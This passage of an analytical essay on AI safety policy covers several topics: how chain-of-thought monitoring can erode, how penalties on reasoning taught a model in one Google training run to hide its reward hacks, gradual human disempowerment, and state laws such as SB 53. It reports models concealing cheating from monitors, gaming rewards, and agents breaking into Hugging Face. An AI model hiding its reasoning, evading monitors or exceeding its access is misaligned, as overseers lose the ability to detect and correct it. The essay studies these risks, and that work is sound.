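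Korbak and colleagues warned about the first four decisions. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) provides evidence for the last. It found that the better a base model (one trained only to predict text) is at predicting text, the more it can later work out without written reasoning. This loss is the hardest to prevent, since no company will refuse to build a better model to keep its reasoning readable.

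### How a safety penalty can reduce safety

Suppose a developer notices a model writing that it will cheat on a coding task and takes the obvious step of penalizing such reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. Because training strengthens whatever earns more reward, it favors the second option, which lets the model keep the reward for cheating.

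*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes the general case, in which a model earns rewards for completing a task and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. In a simple version, breaking the rule brings an extra reward *g*, the monitor catches a fraction *q* of violations, and the penalty for being caught is *f*. Breaking the rule then increases the model's expected reward whenever *g* is greater than *q* × *f*. A penalty about 1.13 times the gain removes the incentive when the monitor catches 89% of violations, but the penalty has to be about 1.57 times the gain when it catches 64%.

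The developer could keep raising the penalty, but a higher penalty also strengthens the model's incentive to avoid detection. Baum concludes that more training can make a model less safe, and that better monitors help but don't remove that incentive.

The penalty would look like a success to the team, which would see fewer alarming passages each week. Unless the team also checked the model's actions, it would have no reason to suspect a problem.

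### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental example of this at Google. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes at length. It was a small run that did not form part of any production model. Google measured three things as training went on:

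- Hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The table applies these percentages to a model that starts with 100 shortcuts, assuming the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
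|---|---|---|
| **Shortcuts taken** | 100 | 126 |
| **Mentioned in the reasoning** | 89 | 80 |
| **Not mentioned** | 11 | 46 |

Shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. The 61% drop is much larger, probably because it measures words rather than shortcuts. A developer who tracked only those words would have thought the problem had more than halved when it had grown.

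Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the visibility of the reasoning. Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first one. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, because models often find more shortcuts as training continues. We also can't estimate from one small run how large the effect would be in a flagship model.

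Google presented the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. That rule is sensible, but here the penalty affected the reasoning even though no one intended it to. A company that adopts the rule therefore also needs to check what text its scoring systems receive.

### What the 2025 paper asked for

Korbak and colleagues had warned about this kind of training in July 2025, in a paper that called the visibility of written reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity." Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon contributed to the paper, but not on behalf of their employers. Korbak was then at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and later joined OpenAI, which dismissed him in October 2026.

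"Chain of Thought Monitorability" recommends that frontier developers create tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehavior, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, if monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

Korbak and colleagues thought it plausible that grading a model's reasoning could sometimes make the model much safer, and that a small loss of visibility into the reasoning might then be worth accepting. They suggested that a developer whose design hides some of the reasoning consider whether to proceed and explain the decision in the system card.

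They also declined to recommend showing the reasoning to users. Showing it would let more people spot problems, but companies might then train models to produce respectable-looking reasoning to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

### Who has started measuring

Researchers answered the first request fairly quickly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed using an ordinary language model to grade whether a reader can follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether the text contains enough of it (coverage).

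In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of how far models can control what they write in their reasoning. The leading models that OpenAI tested scored low, which is reassuring because a model with little control is less able to leave things out.

By November, Pachocki and colleagues were less optimistic. They found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control, and that some design changes let models do more without written reasoning. Their measures are imperfect proxies, but together indicate that models will become harder to monitor as developers make them more intelligent.

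Cheng's post shows why early measurement matters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its written reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it, because OpenAI's test did not exist yet. There was also no earlier score to use as a baseline.

OpenAI and Google have each published substantial evidence, though they measure different things. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover urges every frontier developer to publish how much better its models get at working without written reasoning as their base models improve, and names only OpenAI as having done so. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the European Union's code of practice turns the 2025 request into a filing with the EU's AI Office. Britain's AISI, which tests models before their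 release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening.

### Astra and the pressure to cut costs

The third request, to let monitorability influence decisions about building and releasing models, conflicts most directly with competition. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* revealed that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, Astra. Astra passes information through some of its layers more than once, so it can do more computation before writing anything. This gets better performance out of a smaller model. Jeremy Kahn notes that this was especially attractive at a time when many businesses were complaining about the cost of the most advanced models.

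Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. That is too strong by the standard of the 2025 paper, which allowed such designs if developers weighed the drawbacks and documented the decision. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper, so it was fair to expect an explanation from him.

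Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring, and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4." OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. If so, monitorability influenced the design, as the paper had recommended. Comparing Astra with a 2023 model also avoids a shifting baseline. But the figure does not limit later models, and depth is at best an indirect measure of monitorability.

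Several experts told Jeremy Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Rivals could adopt the technique and take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning, and each company could say it had gone only slightly further than the last. Constantin reports that Pachocki has himself warned against a race that would make models impossible to monitor. But a company that gives up a cheaper design to avoid that race will lose some customers to companies that don't.

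### Was written reasoning ever a faithful record?

Some skeptics think little is lost when a model's written reasoning becomes less informative. Korbak and colleagues themselves cite four studies showing that chains of thought represent a model's reasoning incompletely. A commenter on Marcus (2026), *Red Alert*, argues that the text was never an accurate report of what happens inside a model, and that real security comes from restricting what the model can do. Google's results give this objection some support, because the model left about one hack in nine unmentioned even at the start of the run.

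But a monitor can be useful without a complete record, as long as the text helps it predict or explain what a model does. In Google's run, the reasoning mentioned 89% of the hacks before the penalty took effect. Losing a quarter of that coverage matters even if the text was never fully faithful. Marcus calls chain of thought "a slender thread" but still thinks giving it up for a performance gain is dangerous.

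Skeptics are right that an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that a model is safe, especially on tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning. A chain of thought that reveals a problem is much stronger evidence. Developers also need to restrict what a model can do, and its written reasoning can help them decide what to restrict by showing why it tried something.

### Whether developers can restore what they lose

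Further training may reverse some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output, so that a reader of the reasoning can better predict what the model will do. The method doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't reward the model for satisfying one.

They and their colleagues tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one through compression and another through training against a monitor. It improved monitorability in all three, and it also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not deteriorated.

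The full paper, also titled *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), says researchers still need to find out how well the gains survive further training, particularly as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. Training also can't restore reasoning that people needed to read after an earlier accident. The extra stage costs money, so companies competing on price have a reason to skip it unless a customer or regulator asks for it.

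## The gradual replacement of people in the economy, culture and government

Millions of employers, customers and officials decide where to use the AI models that a handful of companies train. Each may have a good reason to give a task to an AI system instead of a person. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these decisions could add up to a permanent loss of human influence over society, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. As with the loss of the Ithaca railway, nobody would have chosen that outcome.

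A society can depend on machines without losing power to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over where civilization is going and have no realistic way of getting it back. A country could let AI run its hospitals and tax offices and still be in charge, as long as its people could change the goals and the rules.

### Why institutions serve people

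Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and governments give people roughly what they want. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions need people to work, think, fight and pay taxes, so an institution that treats people badly enough eventually stops functioning. This second influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

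In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and pay for labor has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Most of what the economy produces is therefore made by people and for people, which gives them influence as both workers and consumers. If AI replaces human labor, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike hardly hurts a company that can run without its workers, and people who have lost their wages have little money to withhold in a boycott. AI systems may also be better than people at pursuing profits in ways that already cause harm, such as by making media addictive.

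Culture has a similar safeguard. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit disappears if AI systems can create ideas and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues cite the early example of Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models adopt the same personality. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

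Governments depend on people who can say no. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can use their judgment when a rule would be cruel. AI systems that did these jobs obediently would remove that check.

Changes in one area affect the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and win rules that let it replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that losses of human influence in these areas could reinforce one another until people can no longer command resources or influence events, and perhaps cannot even get what they need to survive.

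Ordinary competition creates the pressure to take each step. A firm that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than one that does not. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but have few such obligations for AI. Even the expectation of automation can speed it up, which is another case of path dependence. If students avoid accounting because they think AI will take it over, accountants become scarce, and firms have another reason to automate.

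### From automated firms to a government that needs its citizens less

The table shows one chain of events, from company payrolls to elections, in a hypothetical country that taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%.

| | Before AI | Partly automated | Almost fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total output** | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| **Wages** | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| **Profits** | 40 | 80 | 270 |
| **Tax from wages** | 18 | 21 | 9 |
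| **Tax from profits** | 8 | 16 | 54 |
| **Share of tax that comes from wages** | 69% | 57% | 14% |

One firm replaces some of its staff with AI and cuts its prices, and its competitors do the same to keep their customers. Output grows, and for a while wages do too, because the tasks that still need people become more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified forecast in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. Someone who looked only at paychecks during the rise would think that workers were doing well.

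As automation continues, wages fall, but the government's total revenue rises from 26 to 63. The finance ministry has no reason to object, though most of the revenue now comes from the companies that own the AI.

Before AI, a general strike would have cut off 69% of the government's revenue directly and much of the rest indirectly, since companies could not have made profits without workers. At the end, it would cut off only 14%. The government now has less to lose by ignoring its citizens and less to gain from educating them.

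Finally, the government uses taxes on AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs. This is humane and probably popular, but citizens now depend for their income on a government that hardly needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because it solves an economic problem by making people rely even more on the state to keep acting in their interest.

Their main historical evidence is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on oil or other outside income. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. However, Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remains one. Evidently, a government's sources of income can change without destroying established institutions. But Norway's government still needs people as soldiers, officials and nurses, so its example doesn't show what would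 happen if a state could do without them.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, the researcher Tom Davidson suggests a way for citizens to avoid depending on the state each year. The government would use taxes on AI to give everyone money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Citizens would have an income of their own, although they would still need the government to protect their property.

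### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different kind of gradual catastrophe. An existential risk is one that could lead to human extinction or to a decline from which humanity never recovers. Most writing on AI has assumed that such a catastrophe would be decisive, meaning sudden and large-scale. The usual example is a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible.

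Kasirzadeh's alternative is accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse. Her example, set in 2040, is called "the perfect storm MISTER" after the problems it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made it hard to know what is true, and attackers can get into networks through household devices.

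Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots break out. People who no longer trust the news cannot agree on what is happening, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under the unusual conditions. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

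The reasoning comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connections, grows through feedback and may push the whole system past a tipping point. For example, a government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance, which it then uses to justify more surveillance. Kasirzadeh focuses on the economic, political and military systems because trouble in one quickly reaches the other two.

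A calculation shows why such a system can seem stable until shortly before it fails. Suppose a shock disables 10 services, and each failure causes *r* more failures on average. If *r* is below 1, the expected total number of failures is 10/(1 − *r*).

| Further failures caused by each one (*r*) | Total failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 |

Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 5 failures, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 50. Once *r* reaches 1, the calculation puts no limit on how far the failures spread. If hundreds of separate projects each make the world's systems slightly more interconnected, the project that brings *r* to 1 may be no more reckless than the first.

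Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted economies everywhere. Her reply makes a severe worldwide crisis believable, but it doesn't explain why the collapse would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic.

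She also responds to the objection that accumulating risks are too complex to predict. She agrees that they are complex and argues that this calls for better monitoring. She proposes that separate bodies watch each sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. A central authority would oversee the most advanced AI development, where a decisive catastrophe could begin.

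### Breakdown or loss of control

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the systems that people rely on break down, whereas in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, they keep functioning, perhaps better than ever, but gradually stop serving people's interests. Crime could be low and economic growth high while this happens. The process needs no triggering event, and there might never be a day when anyone could say that people had lost control.

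The two dangers therefore have different warning signs. An increase in power cuts, fraud and market crashes would signal the danger that Kasirzadeh describes, but all three could become rarer while a country's citizens lost influence.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is also closer to cumulative drift than Kasirzadeh's scenario is. Many of her disruptions come from criminals and propagandists, whose actions few people would defend, and the drift lies in the decisions to connect so much to systems that were easy to attack. Kulveit and colleagues' account does not depend on malicious actors, because nearly every step in it saves money, improves a service or helps someone in need.

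Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both accounts for including feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, so that society slides toward catastrophe with little opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so fear of AI could produce mass movements or serious conflict long before AI replaced most workers.

This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, but neither ignores resistance completely. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, citizens resist surveillance, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could help governments predict protests and stop them early. It is unclear whether opposition would come while it could still succeed. If Jedlička is right, early opposition is more likely, but the transition could be violent even if people keep control.

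### EleutherAI's model of AI governability

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has built a mathematical model of a narrower problem. The model estimates how much of the work of building new AI systems will remain cooperative with human oversight as AI systems do more of that work. EleutherAI did not design the model to track gradual disempowerment but thinks it could be adapted to do so. The model still shows how small, unintended failures can compound into a loss of control, and what a warning might look like.

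The central variable is the uncooperative share, the fraction of AI development work that makes future systems harder to oversee or correct. Four other quantities determine how it changes:

- **Leakage** is the fraction of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative behavior in the next generation.
- **Self-propagation** is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself, compared with cooperative work.
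- **The fixed share** is the fraction of misbehavior that developers have both found and learned to correct.
- **Evasion** is the misbehavior that monitoring misses. It grows as systems become more complicated and as uncooperative AI finds ways to avoid detection.

In a simplified version, suppose that leakage is 5%, both kinds of work reproduce equally well, and developers correct 20% of the uncooperative work in each generation. If *q* is the uncooperative share, the next generation's share is 0.8 × [*q* + 0.05 × (1 − *q*)]. The share stops changing when the two are equal, at about 17%. The table gives the long-run share under other assumptions.

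| | Developers correct 10% | Developers correct 20% | Developers correct 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leakage of 5%** | 31% | 17% | 7% |
| **Leakage of 2.5%** | 18% | 9% | 4% |

A 5% leak leads to a much larger problem because each generation inherits most of the previous generation's faults. In the full model, the share of faults that get fixed also changes over time. More uncooperative work means more evasion, which makes the remaining faults harder to correct.

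EleutherAI's central estimate starts with an uncooperative share of 5%, which rises and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, while acknowledging that the line is somewhat arbitrary. Any one of these changes would bring the share below it:

- Leakage is half as high as estimated.
- Uncooperative work reproduces about 30% less effectively than cooperative work.
- Developers put three times as much effort into monitoring.
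- Developers fix known problems six times as fast.

Slightly worse assumptions lead to a complete takeover. Starting with fewer faults does not change the level the share eventually drifts to.

The 25% figure depends heavily on the assumption that all misbehavior reproduces itself. EleutherAI says this is not true today but expects it to become closer to true. If only a tenth of misbehavior reproduced itself, the share would end up at about 1.5%. The model is therefore more useful for showing what researchers should measure than for predicting what will happen.

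It also has no moment at which people hand over control. Nothing special happens at what EleutherAI calls parity, when AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. In the central estimate, the uncooperative share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years after parity.

### What an early warning could tell us

EleutherAI ran the model many times with different assumptions, and 35% of the runs ended well. It then tested a simple warning sign, whether observed misbehavior at parity was higher than it is today. Of the runs where it was not higher, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of those where it was. Making the same check when AI was contributing five times as much as people gave 79% and 22%.

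Rising misbehavior is a good reason to worry, but a lack of observed misbehavior is only weak reassurance. For every run that ended well, another ended badly even though its observed misbehavior stayed within two percentage points of the good run's.

EleutherAI proposes that developers keep old models, along with the tests and working conditions of the time, and retest the models as methods improve. When new tests stop finding more faults in an old model, researchers can estimate how many the original tests missed. Retesting would help developers correct their current estimates, though it would always reveal more about past models than about the newest one. The old models would also give developers a fixed point of comparison, which NASA's reviewers lacked when they judged each eroded O-ring against the last.

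### Would loyal AI advisers be enough?

Davidson doubts that everyone could lose power if AI systems were truthful and loyal. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would have advisers warning them that they were about to lose control. These leaders would be few enough to negotiate and would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. The process would also be gradual, so people could respond once they understood it better. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

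Kulveit replied that AI systems inside institutions will probably serve the institution rather than the people who nominally run it. If a government's AI serves the state, officials may come to approve decisions they no longer really make. If it serves the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship.

One of his co-authors added that leaders might give up control knowingly, by accepting a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and let their AI take over afterward. Each leader who accepted would pressure the others to do the same. Even when cooperation would benefit everyone, the parties can fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

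Good advice also does not guarantee action. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* cites climate change, where extensive scientific agreement has not produced an adequate response. A comment on that piece adds that AI advisers may have little political use until the models are already good enough to disempower most people.

Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, and companies might stop giving honest answers about subjects that make them look bad. He found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but still thought the outcome unlikely.

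Loyal advisers would probably prevent the worst outcomes, since nearly everyone wants to avoid starvation and would understand a warning about it. They are less likely to prevent a slow loss of influence during an economic boom, because they would be warning about something that hasn't hurt anyone yet. Waiting for clear evidence is also riskier than Davidson suggests, because people would meanwhile be losing the votes, money and reliable information they need to respond. The MIRV negotiators faced a similar problem, since a test ban was most useful before anyone knew how badly they would need it.

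### Ownership and votes without labor

People can own companies and vote without having a job. Pensioners do both, and politicians pay close attention to them. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income from their work will go to the people who own them. If they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages. Humanity as a whole would keep its economic power, though most people might lose theirs to a small group of owners.

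Kulveit answered that keeping a share of a rapidly changing economy is hard. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landowners who began the Industrial Revolution rich and still lost ground to entrepreneurs. One reply to Davidson noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, where the public can buy its shares, but it did so only after becoming enormously valuable.

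Suppose that people own 90% of an economy growing at 20% a year, but their investments grow at only 10%. After twenty years they are almost seven times richer but own only 16% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but lose their say over what the economy is for. Davidson objects that somebody has to own the other 84%. If the owners are a few billionaires, the result is extreme inequality. Humanity as a whole loses out only if the owners are AI systems, or companies that no person effectively controls.

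Property also depends on a government willing to protect it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but they couldn't if their labor were worthless. Votes likewise depend on a government willing to count them and obey the result.

Kulveit compared future citizens to the British king. The government still collects taxes in the king's name, but he cannot spend them as he likes. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, and Parliament overthrew James II. That history suggests that people with formal power fight to keep it, which supports Davidson's argument, but it also suggests that they can lose.

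Davidson's argument is a convincing reply to the claim that everyone would lose power. But it gives little reassurance to most of the people whose lives would change, since they own few assets and would have to rely on the goodwill of those who own many. They could find that outcome unacceptable even if some humans stayed in charge.

### The record of past automation

Machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries, and people in industrial countries are now richer and have more political rights than when this began. Labor's share of American output has stayed steady, which is good evidence that earlier machines did not make workers unnecessary.

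Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complicated ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. AI can increasingly do both, and if it becomes better and cheaper at nearly everything, displaced workers will have no more complicated job to move into.

The reply is sound, but it rests on a prediction about how much AI will eventually be able to do. People may keep some jobs because others prefer a human nurse, judge or musician, or because the law requires one. The argument is also hard to test early, because if wages rise until automation is almost complete, healthy wages today are compatible with both views.

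### When delegation is the better choice

Some delegation is an improvement. If AI misses fewer tumors than human readers do, for example, letting it read a hospital's scans would save lives. Davidson argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) presents a framework in which humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI.

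Reversibility matters more here than it did for the O-rings, because the harm is the loss of reversibility itself. The hospital can go back to human readers as long as it still employs and trains some. If every hospital stops training them, the sensible decision to replace them becomes very hard to undo, even though no single hospital caused that.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to slow the process, including laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue to subsidize human work, and limits on what AI systems can own. They expect these to be stopgaps. A country that gives up some of the benefits of AI to keep its people influential may fall behind one that does not, so the measures would need international agreement. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

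### Measuring human influence

People can respond to a gradual loss of influence only if they can detect it. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and government, but each indicator could mislead in its own way.

| Area | Proposed indicators | How they could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | AI's share of output; share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; unsupervised spending by AI | A manager may formally approve a decision that AI has really made |
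| **Culture** | Share of popular content made mainly by people; number and depth of relationships with AI | People may publish AI-written work under their own names |
| **Government** | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security; whether democratic pressure still changes policy | Laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI |
| **Links between them** | Use of AI in lobbying and financial regulation | A company's AI may be hard to tell apart from its human lobbyists |

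National accounts divide income between labor and capital, so payments for AI's work are mostly recorded as part of company profits. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want AI's share of output counted separately.

The 2026 data cover only parts of this. The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes is one of the few figures for how much of an organization's work AI does. Engineers still direct Claude, however, so the figure does not measure AI's share of control. Counting only AI's output would exaggerate how much influence people have lost, and counting only human approvals would understate it.

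*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI assistants for signs of what it calls situational disempowerment, in which using an assistant distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to judgments that are not really their own. Following an AI's advice does not count by itself. *Who's in Charge?* also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If so, employment figures could look normal for years while the people on those teams made fewer of the decisions over time.

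Even good measurements would not settle how much loss of human influence is too much. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points for human influence among the open research questions, so no government has yet promised to act when any of these indicators reaches a specific level.

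## Laws and outside reviewers that hold developers to earlier standards

Several governments now hold AI companies to the safety policies those companies write, but none has said how much lost human influence would make it act. A law or an outside reviewer can interrupt drift by setting a baseline, revealing a change or stopping a step. In 2026 it was much easier to find out that a company had loosened a rule than to stop it from doing so.

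### What California's SB 53 makes binding

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these developers must publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of models it uses internally.

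A developer must also comply with its framework. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy mainly risked its reputation. Now it also risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue for. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

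But the company decides how strict its framework is and can change it. After a "material modification," it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change or accept the justification. The law also does not define "material modification," as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

Suppose a framework requires two months of testing before each release. On March 1 the company cuts this to two weeks, and on March 15 it releases a model. Read literally, the law lets the company wait until March 31, sixteen days after the release, to publish and explain the change. The company must summarize its risk assessments when it releases the model, and it can't mislead anyone about its compliance, so a careful reader might notice the change sooner.

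Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 would have easily met this standard, because the company published its reasons with the new policy. It is also unclear whether the law covered that commitment, since Anthropic had written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces.

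Checking compliance is another weak point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that legislators removed the audits to address opponents' concerns and also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

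### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became weaker in a similar way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The version legislators first passed barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act, which Hochul signed in March 2026, relies on transparency instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

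New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California. It also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use that power to define "material modification" without new legislation. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has not been enforced yet.

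The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A company that signs may go ahead with a model only if it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable, using criteria from its own framework.

| | California | New York, as amended | European Union |
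|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sees the framework** | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office in full; the public may get a summary |
| **When the framework changes** | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | Record how and why in a changelog; send it to the AI Office within five business days |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
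| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ greatly in size. Anthropic took in just under $17 billion from July to September 2026. At that rate, a $1 million penalty equals about eight minutes of revenue, while a penalty of three percent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

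The AI Act sends disclosures to regulators, whereas California's SB 53 has developers publish transparency reports on their websites (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Regulators can read what a company would redact from a public document, but outsiders then depend on them to notice a change and object to it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and demand that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

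The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with such laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish and implement safety frameworks. Under that consensus, developers make most of the decisions about how safe their models must be.

### Incidents below the reporting threshold

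OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law's definitions, a loss of control or the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term refers to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

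The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. It requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

These definitions spare companies from reporting every glitch, but they also exclude most near misses, which provide the earliest evidence of drift. A similar rule at NASA would have required a report on the *Challenger* disaster but not on the O-ring erosion that preceded it.

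State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it in 2024. OpenAI also asked for a stronger law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the request as a break with the assumption that companies always want fewer rules. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, not only after release. This change would cover the stage at which the July attack happened. It would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, so it would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than an equally strict promise of its own.

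### The first disputed release under SB 53

The first public test of SB 53 was a dispute over how to read OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that watches AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its framework called for safeguards at that level against a model acting on its own goals. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

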